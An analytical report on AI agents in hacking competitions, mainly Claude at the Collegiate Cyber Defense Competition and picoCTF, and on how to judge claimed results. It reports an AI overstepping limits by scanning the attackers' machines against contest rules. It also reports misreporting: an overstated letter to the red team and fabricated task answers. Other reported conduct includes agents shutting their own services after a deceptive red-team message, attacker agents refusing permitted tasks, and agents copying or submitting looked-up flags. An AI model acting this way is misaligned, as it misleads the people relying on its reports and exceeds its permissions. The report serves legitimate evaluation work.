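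The 2026 DEF CON final is even harder to interpret. Finalists could reportedly use AI without restriction, so every team may have had agents looking for flaws, writing patches and reading traffic. No published breakdown separates the agents' work from that of the human players. The final ranking therefore reflects the combined performance of people and their AI tools, and it can't show how good the agents were.

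An agent playing alone would have had trouble reaching that final because the qualifying round penalized solving puzzles by AI alone. Earlier organizers had made special arrangements for Mayhem, but there is no sign that the organizers in 2025 or 2026 did the same for a language-model agent.

No language-model agent playing alone appears to have a published rank against human teams in an attack-defense contest, at DEF CON or at the university-run events. Mayhem's last place in 2016 is still the only such result for a machine. It is almost no guide to how today's agents would place, because they work differently and can use ordinary operating systems.

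## AI teams defending networks against human attackers

Claude's placings are known for four events of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), where it had to keep a company network running while professional attackers adapted to its moves. It finished 10th of 28 teams, 6th of 9, 5th of 9 and 7th of 11. Claude appears to be the only language-model agent with published placings against human teams in a contest where opponents respond. The comparison is narrow because the other teams were students, the teams could only defend, and in 2026 the attackers also had AI agents.

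### The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition

CIAS, a security center at the University of Texas at San Antonio, hosted the first CCDC event in April 2005. More than 200 colleges took part in the 2025 season, and ten reached the national final, according to CIAS's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*.

A college may enter up to eight full-time students, at most two of them graduate students. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for 2026, ban outside help, even overnight between days of play. Students may not start conversations with the attackers during play, and the organizers disqualify any team that attacks a system outside its own network.

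The organizers make each network vulnerable on purpose, and the attackers begin at once. Qweary (2026), a blogger who played on the red team, reports in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that the attackers at the 2026 national final took control of one team's Windows network within 15 minutes.

A student who competed on a defending team in the March 2025 Western regional, moonpiedumplings (2025), counted about 39 machines on three networks in *WRCCDC Regionals Writeup*, with one network largely cut off from the internet. The team had only three usable workstations at first and five later, so most of its members couldn't work on the network at the same time. During the event, the organizers physically removed some of the machines. Teams had to restore the lost services elsewhere, and only four managed it. The attackers used the distraction to break into other machines.

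Meanwhile, the teams receive business tasks, which players call injects. At one regional event, students had to draw a diagram of their network, write a password policy and compose a poem about good security practices (WWU, 2026). Volunteers posing as customers also asked for help, in one case with killing a spider.

### How the three parts make up the score

Teams earn points for keeping services running and for completing business tasks, and lose points when the red team breaks in. Each region sets its own weights. NECCDL, which runs the northeastern events, gives half of the possible points for services and half for tasks, and deducts up to half of the possible total for break-ins. The score is therefore

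$$\text{score}=S+B-R$$

where $S$ is the points for services, $B$ the points for business tasks and $R$ the deduction for break-ins. ALCCDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from another region, gives a similar split between services and tasks.

Software checks each service at fixed intervals. In the Northeast, each check adds points only if it succeeds. A team can reduce $R$ by submitting an incident report that explains how an attacker got in, what the attack affected and how the team will repair it. Under the national rules, a vague or incomplete report earns nothing, and in the Northeast a very poor one can lose the team more points.

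Suppose 10,000 points are available under the northeastern weights:

| | Team A, better at defense | Team B, better at tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 90% of 5,000 = 4,500 | 60% of 5,000 = 3,000 |
| Business tasks | 40% of 5,000 = 2,000 | 85% of 5,000 = 4,250 |
| Break-ins | −1,500 | −2,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,750 |

Team A wins by 250 points. But if team B recovers 500 of its lost points by writing good incident reports, it finishes ahead, even though its services were down much more often. A team's CCDC rank therefore depends partly on office work such as report writing.

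The tasks also make doing nothing a worse strategy than it was in the Cyber Grand Challenge. A team that did nothing would get no points for tasks, so it could earn at most half of the total, even before attackers took points away.

### Claude's four known placings

Anthropic published an account of the two 2025 entries, but neither Anthropic nor the organizers appear to have published one for 2026. The Star covers the national final, but nearly everything known about the March 2026 regional comes from Qweary's blog post *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026). Qweary attacked Claude's team at that event and had built an AI tool for doing so, so the account is first-hand but not neutral. Qweary also mentions that Anthropic fielded two AI teams at the qualifier before that regional, but their placings don't appear to have been published, so the table leaves them out. An asterisk marks facts that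 rest on Qweary's posts alone.

| | Western qualifier, Feb 2025 | Western regional, Mar 2025 | Western regional, Mar 2026 | National final, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 10th of 28 | 6th of 9 | 5th of 9* | 7th of 11 |
| Student teams behind Claude | 18 of 27 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8* | 4 of 10 |
| Playing time | 8 hours | 16 hours over two days | Two days* | Two days |
| Agents | Number unknown | Number unknown | 30 to 40* | Up to 32 |
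| Human help | Minimal | Minimal | Two Anthropic fellows ran the entry; amount of help unknown* | Little |
| Advantages | Attackers pressed Claude less | No security cameras to defend | No control panel, thermal printer or camera to defend* | Two attackers, when each team faced two to four* |
| Handicaps | An outdated tool for running commands | Command line only | Attackers had prepared for an AI team* | Attackers relied heavily on Claude Code |

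Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* describes the help Claude received in its 2025 contests, taken as a group, as minimal. Staff mostly stepped in when Claude needed software installed.

At the March 2026 regional, the student teams had to defend equipment that Claude's team didn't, which was an important difference. Each student team had a camera, a printer and, on the second day, a panel with lights and sirens that represented a hydroelectric plant. The attackers set off the sirens whenever they liked, and some teams unplugged the panel and accepted the lost points. In 2025, Anthropic said that copying the human teams' setup exactly wasn't feasible, so there may have been other differences that it didn't list.

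The numbers of agents and students are hard to compare. The thirty-two agents are copies of one program, so they tend to share its blind spots, but they don't have to wait for a keyboard. No account gives the cost of running them. At the March 2026 regional, Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude use, while Qweary describes the AI team's supply as unlimited.

Claude also played under different rules. The national rules admit only full-time students and exclude exhibition teams from the rankings, so Claude's place at the national final was presumably unofficial. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) confirms that a student team finished sixth, one place above Claude, but the official seventh place would have gone to the student team just below Claude. The rules also forbid a team's own tools from using cloud computing outside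 the contest, so an AI team that runs on Anthropic's servers would need an exemption.

### Speed, parallel work and persistence

In 2025, Anthropic gave its agents specialized roles, such as securing machines or responding to break-ins. It reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams. But Anthropic doesn't say which of the two events this refers to, and in the first one the attackers went easier on Claude.

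At the March 2026 regional, by contrast, Claude's team had more service failures than most student teams and lost more points to the attackers, according to Qweary. Both accounts may be right, since the networks, the attackers and probably the models were different. But the 2026 result weakens the 2025 one as evidence that Claude was especially good at keeping services up.

Dividing the work among many agents suits this kind of contest. WWU's team captain said coordination was the main logistical problem for eight people defending about as many computers. Some agents can work on different machines while others write up business tasks. During the March 2026 regional, Claude printed a letter to the red team listing seven incident reports and the repair of several services, all while it was completing five tasks. Claude also boasted in the letter that it didn't sleep or take breaks.

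On its own, the letter would have made the network seem much more secure than it was. It named a machine as the attackers' control server, which Qweary says was wrong. It also mentioned a hidden account that Claude had found. Qweary had planted that account as a decoy, hoping Claude would remove it and stop looking, and thinks the trick worked.

None of the accounts reports how quickly Claude responded to a break-in, so the evidence for its speed in live defense is how much it produced and how quickly it solved challenges in puzzle contests.

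### Losing track of the task

At the March 2025 regional, one server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation was made of text characters, which soon reached the limit on how much text Claude could take in at once. As in the long puzzle contests, the system then summarized the session and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude. But the summary was about fish, so the new copy didn't know it was supposed to log in to a server, and Claude never got into that machine.

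Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who ran the entries, told Axios that a person can stop the animation by pressing Control-C. The student moonpiedumplings faced a similar problem at the same event when attackers took over the team's router and set it to play a long video in the terminal at every login. Escaping the video took a tedious series of key presses each time, but the student still knew the purpose of the login and later found a terminal program that didn't trigger the video.

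It isn't clear who installed the aquarium, so it may have been a prank by the organizers rather than a response to anything Claude did. An attacker who knew about this weakness could still lock Claude out of a machine without breaking anything. A tool that limited how much text each command returned would probably fix this weakness, so it isn't evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do.

The February 2025 qualifier exposed another problem with long sessions, as Claude eventually stopped working on its tasks and began writing philosophical reflections. *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025) describes this as a lapse into security philosophy when the model was overwhelmed. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand the behavior but has seen similar drift in other long sessions. While the model is drifting, the attackers keep working and unanswered business tasks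 pile up.

### More answers than good answers

Qweary believes that Claude's team submitted more responses to business tasks at the March 2026 regional than all the other teams combined. The volunteers who judged these responses found over half of them nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

The first claim is hard to accept as a count of tasks, because all nine teams received the same ones. To beat the other eight combined, Claude's team would have needed to complete more than eight times as many tasks as the average student team, or to submit several responses to the same task. Qweary was attacking networks, not grading answers, so the claim is best read as an impression that Claude wrote a great deal.

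The usable answers still seem to have helped. Claude's team finished ahead of half the student teams, even though it trailed most of them on services and on losses to the attackers. Business tasks are the rest of the score, so they probably account for the higher finish. In the Northeast, late answers earn nothing and the published rules list no deduction for bad ones. If the Western region scores tasks the same way, a team gains by answering everything quickly, even if many answers are poor. A real company would gain much less, because someone would have to read every answer and work out which to trust.

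### When the attackers talked to the defenders

Claude wrote a letter to the red team in response to a business task that asked each team to print a message. The attackers wrote back, partly to mislead Claude, and encouraged it to distrust some of its own services and files.

Shortly afterwards, another attacker knocked out the team's router. When it came back, Claude's agents began restoring their services but then shut some of them down, apparently because they mistook these services for the attackers' work. The agents eventually corrected the mistake, but many services were slow to recover.

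Qweary's explanation is plausible but not certain, because it comes from one of the people who sent the message and nobody has published the agents' logs. The attackers really had hidden things on the network, so Claude had good reason to be suspicious, and the router failure could have caused some of the confusion. Defending agents also damage their own services when nobody has deceived them, as they often did in the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, so the message may have triggered an existing tendency.

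People also fall for deception. At the 2026 national final, one student team gave a username and password to attackers posing as volunteers in a chat program. But a person who receives a message from an opponent will usually suspect a trick, whereas Claude's agents seem to have treated the one they received as information about their network. The national rules would normally have kept a student team from opening such a conversation, so the organizers had evidently made an exception.

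Claude's team also scanned and probed the attackers' machines. The organizers treated this as a breach of the rules and spoke to the people running the team, but they let its fifth-place finish stand. The national rules call for immediate disqualification if a team takes offensive action outside its own network, so a student team might have been treated more harshly.

### The attackers' agents

The attackers at both 2026 events were people, but many of them used AI agents. About three weeks before the March regional, Qweary finished building a group of Claude agents that could explore networks, attack them and record what they found. Anthropic paid for some of the attackers' use of Claude, so it supported all sides of the contest.

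Qweary reported more than 30 successful attacks on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 over an entire event in the past. Part of the increase may have been because the network had nearly twice as many scored services as at earlier events that season. Comparing the eight student volunteers on the red team is a better test, since four used the agents and four didn't. Qweary says the difference was immense but gives no figures for the two groups, and adds that the students who worked by hand may have learned more.

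At the national final, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, the two attackers assigned to attack Claude's team, had Claude Code plan and carry out much of their attack, and they sometimes left the room while it worked. Cowen's agent found a default password while he was at lunch, so Claude's team had probably left it in place. If so, the defending AI agents made a beginner's mistake that an attacking agent found without human help.

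The attackers' agents made mistakes as well. The Star reports that one of them, run by attacker Dan Borges, installed malicious software on his own computer to see what it would do. Others refused to attack, particularly when the target was a simulated water plant. Anthropic temporarily flagged Qweary's account for a possible violation of its terms. Cowen said the agents were only as good as the people using them. Cowen and Anderson gave theirs narrow jobs and watched for serious errors.

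Student defenders found that an AI assistant can become a target. At the March 2026 regional, an attacker stole the teams' access keys for Claude and read all their conversations with it. The attackers could have learned from these conversations what each team was worried about and planned to do next, whereas nobody in a puzzle contest would want to read them.

### How much weight the placings can bear

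Claude competed against opponents who responded to what it did and finished ahead of 11 of the 26 student teams in the two regionals and the national final, a little below the middle of the field. That is a substantial result for an entry that ran with little human help for two days at a time. Claude scored nothing in the two hardest puzzle contests it entered in spring 2025, but it finished ahead of three student teams at that year's regional.

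The fields were small, and some of the teams were weak. At the 2025 regional, moonpiedumplings' team had only one person who had been to a regional before, had less than two months to prepare and expected to come last. The national final had a stronger field because its ten teams had qualified through regional events. Claude had come fifth in the Western region, which sent at most its top two teams in 2026, but Anthropic arranged for it to play in the final.

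The move from sixth place to fifth at the Western regional between 2025 and 2026 is not evidence for or against progress. One place in a field of nine can depend on a single bad hour. By 2026 the students and the network had changed, the student teams also had Claude, and the attackers had agents. Claude had changed too. According to Axios, Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time of the spring 2025 contests, while the 2026 letter to the red team carried the name Opus, a different line of models. The placings are also weak evidence about models released since April 2026.

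The attackers also decide how hard to press. The organizers want students to learn, and the red team's leader at the March 2026 regional told attackers to ease off some teams and press others harder. Attackers treated Claude more gently in its first event, in February 2025, but at the 2026 regional it faced an attacker who had studied the weaknesses of AI defenders. At the national final, each team had its own attackers, so Claude and the students faced different people. Anthropic logged the Claude use it paid for in March 2026, by both defenders and attackers, and could probably say more about what each side's agents did.

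A team can also finish in the middle of the rankings with a badly compromised network. Qweary helped attack the team that finished one place above Claude at the national final. That team had fewer than 1,000 points for services, and the organizers had accepted reports from its attackers worth more than 2,500 points. If the two figures use the same scale, most of its score must have come from business tasks. Yet Qweary considered it an exceptional team, and it was the only one whose services stayed up when the red team activated malicious software on every network at once.

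## How to check a claimed competition result

In March 2025 Claude solved 32 of the 41 puzzles at picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's puzzle contest, and finished 297th of 10,460 teams. Anthropic calls this the top 3% globally. That percentage is correct, but it doesn't show how good Claude was or whom it beat. Seven questions help to establish both. The first is whether anyone could respond to the entrant. It comes first because if nobody could, the result isn't evidence about opponents who respond, whatever the answers to the other six.

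### Could an opponent respond?

The rules on what teams may do to each other usually show whether an AI system faced fixed targets or opponents who respond. picoCTF's *Competition Rules* (2025) ban attacks on other teams and on any machine that isn't a designated target, so Claude faced only fixed targets. Someone who misses this may take a good rank as evidence that an agent can handle a defender who patches or an attacker who changes tactics.

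People use "live" both for contests with human attackers and for any contest still in progress, so the word doesn't establish whether an opponent could respond. Even if the rules let an opponent respond, it's worth checking that one did, because the red team may have gone easy on the entrant, as in Claude's first CCDC event.

### Who acted, the machine or people with it?

"Autonomous" can mean that nobody touched the system, or only that nobody solved a puzzle by hand. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) reports that an autonomous agent placed fifth, capturing 38 of 45 flags without manual intervention. But 0ca also watched for agents that gave up and encouraged them to try new approaches. This was a small amount of human help, because deciding that a puzzle deserves another attempt is part of solving it.

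People can also help an agent before the competition starts by writing what they know into its instructions. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) therefore bans hints for specific challenges and hard-coded solutions. The best evidence that the agent solved a challenge itself is a complete log. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contest in which a flag earned nothing if the log didn't show the steps leading to it.

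The human role at picoCTF changed during the event. Anthropic reports that Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was typing puzzles into a chat window, and that it did far better with Kali Linux. The 297th place therefore combines results from more than one setup. It probably understates what Claude could have done with Kali Linux from the start, but a reader who assumes the whole run was autonomous would credit Claude with some of the researcher's work.

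The human teams need the same check. picoCTF put no limits on tools, so the teams that Claude beat may have used AI too. Some organizers rank people who play without AI separately, but unless they enforce the rule, they rely on what teams report. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026) describes a "humans only" scoreboard at another event, where there were no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. For the RITSEC contest, sylvie's team instead banned using language models to solve puzzles and enforced the ban.

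### Who was in the field, and how is it counted?

Of the 10,460 teams at picoCTF, 6,533 solved at least one puzzle. Claude was in the top 2.8% of all teams and the top 4.5% of those 6,533. The second figure is a better measure, since many of the other 3,927 teams may never have played. It slightly understates Claude's performance, because some of those teams presumably tried and failed.

picoCTF is aimed at middle and high-school students, but anyone aged 13 or over can enter. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work at the institute that runs the contest, reports that only 4,338 of the 14,286 participants in 2026, or 30%, were school students. If the 2025 field was similar, Claude mostly competed against people older than the teenagers the puzzles were written for. It would be wrong to describe the result as a win over a field of schoolchildren or a field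 of professionals.

Comparing percentages between years is also risky. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams in 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's figure for 2025. Their count implies an average of 4.8 people per team, which is hard to believe if the 2025 limit of five still applied. Kearns and colleagues and Anthropic probably define a team differently.

Any percentage needs the same care. For example, the ACTION AI Institute says that 77% of the planted flaws in the AIxCC final were found, but the corrected figure is 86%.

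### Were the challenges new?

An agent can solve an old puzzle by remembering or looking up a published solution, so it matters when the puzzles were written and whether the agent could search the web. The picoCTF puzzles were new, and the rules banned publishing answers until the contest ended, so Claude is unlikely to have seen the exact answers. It had probably seen similar ones, because easier puzzles are often minor variations on older ones, as Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) points out.

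Even when the puzzles are new, an agent can search for answers during the contest. In 2026, several picoCTF players told the organizers that their agents had found made-up flags on websites that supposedly held the answers, and had submitted them without checking.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared how the same agents performed on old and new puzzles. They ran two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three models on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023. They also entered the agents in five online contests in July and August 2025. All the agents shared one team account, which submitted only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the entry barely affected the human ranking. Each agent saw only its own progress and had three attempts at every puzzle, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

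| Model | Agent | Solved on the public benchmark | Solved in new contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All six combinations did worse on the new puzzles, but they all faced the same puzzles, so these aren't six independent tests. Lee and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. Judging from the percentages, there were 176 new puzzles, and each combination solved between 9 and 17 of them.

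The models may have learned solutions to the old puzzles during training. To test this, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to use no "pre-trained knowledge" about the task and to rely on its own reasoning. With two of the models, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take the drop as a sign that the models had memorized solutions, but the instruction may also have kept the models from using ordinary expertise.

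The new puzzles may also have been harder. The contest-tracking site CTFtime gives each event a weight based on participation, results and votes, which players use as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the new contests and 31.6 for the old ones. But two of the new contests, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, account for the whole difference, and the other three had weights of about 25.

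The published rankings put an upper limit on the agents' success rate in the three lighter contests. Counting each combination separately, the agents solved 66 new puzzles, at least seven of them in the two heavy contests. Their success rate in the lighter three was therefore at most 9.1%, well below 14.4%, even though these contests had lower weights than the benchmark's average.

Difficulty as CTFtime measures it therefore doesn't explain the gap. The difficulty of individual puzzles may still explain part of it, because CTFtime gives a weight to a whole event rather than to each puzzle. Some authors in 2025 may also have written puzzles that they expected language models to find hard. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right.

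Researchers found much clearer evidence of looked-up answers when they gave D-CIPHER a web search tool. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases in which it used an existing solution, including 63 in which it copied the flag. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package and printed the answer. If each case was a separate solved puzzle, removing them all would leave a success rate of 10.9%, below the 12.6% it achieved without the search tool.

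The researchers had told this agent to begin with a web search, and in one prompt they suggested looking for "techniques and solutions", so an agent without those instructions might do this less often. The 71 cases also can't explain the 14.4%, which came from agents without the search tool.

The five new contests were puzzle contests, so the gap doesn't measure how agents perform against opponents who respond. The 6.3% is also a poor guide to what agents can do now, since all three models date from before the summer of 2025. The old benchmark was still somewhat useful, because it ranked the three models in the same order as the new contests.

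### What time, money and parallel copies did the entrant use?

More attempts produce more solved puzzles. SC Media describes a test in which AI agents found certain flaws in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 per run. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a good chance of succeeding at least once in five tries:

$$1-0.7^5\approx0.83$$

If a report lists a flaw only as found, readers can't tell whether the system needed one run or five. This matters because an opponent who notices the first failed attempt may prevent a second.

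A useful report gives the hours of play, the number of copies of the model, the spending on models and the staff time. Anthropic doesn't give the cost or the number of copies for picoCTF. The contest lasted ten days and limited teams to five people, but the rules set no limit on copies of a model. So Claude's rank can't show whether it cost less than a student team or needed less work.

In the March 2026 contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, the Include Security author used Claude Code on a $100-a-month plan, opened a separate window for each puzzle and occasionally steered the model. The company's team earned 6,065 of a possible 6,244 points and finished 17th.

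According to Include Security, the top ten teams had automated the whole process. Their software watched for new puzzles, started several agents on each one and submitted flags as soon as they appeared. The winner, Veria Labs, ran a small model, which finished the easy puzzles quickly, alongside a slower one that did better on hard puzzles. A third model passed useful discoveries between them. Both teams could solve nearly everything, but Veria Labs had built a faster system, so its higher rank doesn't mean that it had much better AI.

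### What does the score reward, and how were ties broken?

CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) confirms that Veria Labs came first of 688 teams at BSidesSF, but it also shows that the first 16 teams all had the full 6,244 points. Include Security says speed decided the order, so Veria Labs was the fastest of 16 teams that solved everything. CTFtime's rating points exaggerate the difference among these teams, with 50 for Veria Labs and 26.6 for the team in 16th place.

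Every puzzle at BSidesSF 2026 had at least 25 solves, so the contest was too easy to separate the best teams by what they could solve. In 2025, only the winner came close to solving everything. The Include Security author, who placed fifth competing alone that year, estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

Kearns and colleagues report that 1,500 points separated first and fiftieth place at picoCTF in 2025, and that there was no gap in 2026, when the top 50 teams solved every puzzle. Claude left nine puzzles unsolved in 2025, so ties at the top didn't affect it. But the rules cover only ties between teams that solved everything, so it isn't clear how the organizers ordered any teams with the same score as Claude.

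Some scores reward things other than hacking. In 2025, the contest that Xi and colleagues describe awarded 50% of its basic score for creativity, 30% for solved puzzles and 20% for the presentation. A team could solve every puzzle and still lose to one with a more original agent. On bug bounty leaderboards, many reports of minor flaws can outrank a few reports of serious ones. In contests that award points for keeping services running, such as the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a team's score needs to be compared with the score it would get by doing nothing.

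### Who reports the result?

The organizers' final standings are the best place to start, because entrants choose which events to mention and which moment in each to describe. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that their agent CAI achieved "Rank #1 at multiple events". CAI won the AI division at NeuroGrid, but at Dragos it led only for a while and finished sixth.

A second source helps only if it has its own evidence. Kearns and colleagues repeat the claim about first places and call CAI autonomous, although people had helped it at Dragos. They do add that CAI's advantage came in the opening hours and didn't last until the final standings.

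Standings can confirm a team's result, but not how much of the work people did. For example, Shapira relays Veria Labs' statement that its agent solved all 52 puzzles at BSidesSF. The standings confirm only the team's place and full score.

The picoCTF result is Anthropic's report on its own product. Anthropic also published results from two contests in which Claude solved nothing, so it did not report only successes. The picoCTF result is evidence that Claude, with a person's help for part of the time, did better than about 95% of the teams that solved at least one puzzle. The puzzles were meant mainly for school students, and the result doesn't show how Claude would do against opponents who respond.

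### How to measure the effect of an opponent

Contests with and without responding opponents usually also differ in their tasks, rules and entrants. Claude scored zero at PlaidCTF and came sixth of nine at CCDC a week earlier, but those two results don't show what difference the red team made. Measuring that would take a controlled test that changed only the opponents.

The same agent would play the same unpublished services under two conditions, with the same time, budget, tools and number of copies in each. In the passive condition, the other teams' services would keep running and receive new flags each round, but nobody would patch them or attack the agent. In the opposed condition, opponents would patch their services, read network traffic, copy exploits and attack the agent. The agent would start each match with no memory of earlier ones, which human players can't do.

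To help explain any difference, organizers could add a third condition in which they replay the patches and attacks from an earlier match at their original times, whatever the agent does. The agent would still have to deal with attacks and patched targets, but no opponent would react to it. If it did as badly against the replay as against live opponents, the extra work of handling attacks and the patched targets would explain its difficulties. If it did worse against live opponents, their ability to react probably mattered.

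Total scores against passive and active opponents wouldn't be comparable, because passive opponents never take points from the agent. It would be better to count the flags the agent captured and the rounds in which it lost its own flags. Active opponents might even help the agent capture more flags, since it could copy other teams' exploits.

The test would need many matches. If the agent breaks in with probability $p_1$ against passive targets and $p_2$ against opponents, the number of matches needed in each condition is roughly

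$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 95 matches in each condition. The study by Balassone and colleagues had 23 matches. Matches on the same service tend to have the same result, so playing 12 services eight times each would provide less evidence than playing 96 different services once each.

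Organizers of an ordinary attack-defense contest could run a simpler test by adding one copy of each service that stays unpatched and earns no points. Every round, the agent would run its exploits against that copy and its opponents' copies. If an exploit kept working on the unpatched copy but failed elsewhere, that would show that the opponents' defenses had stopped it. The test wouldn't measure how much the opponents' attacks distracted the agent.

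### What organizers would have to record, and the cost in realism

Organizers would have to record the agent's model version and instructions, every command and its output, the number of copies, the spending and the time of every human intervention. They would also need the opponents' records, showing when they installed each patch, what traffic they had seen, how many people worked against the agent and whether those people used AI. Without these records, nobody could tell whether the opponents installed a patch in response to the agent's attack or would have installed it anyway.

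Teams may not want to hand over such records, since they sometimes disguise their traffic to keep rivals from learning their methods. Organizers could promise to keep them private until the contest ends, but some teams might still save their best techniques for another event.

The controls would also remove parts of a normal contest. A fixed budget would stop an entrant from running hundreds of copies of its agent, as a well-funded attacker could. Opponents would be told to press the agent equally hard in every match, so they couldn't decide to ignore it and attack the leader. The agent's builders couldn't repair it overnight, as Mayhem's builders did at DEF CON.

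Human opponents would be the hardest part to control. A team that has played a service knows its flaws, so each match would need new people or new services, and the opponents' skill would vary. Organizers could use AI opponents for most matches and human teams for the rest, but the AI matches would measure only how well the agent performs against other AI systems. They might not include tricks that people invent, such as the backdoored patches that SRLabs describes.
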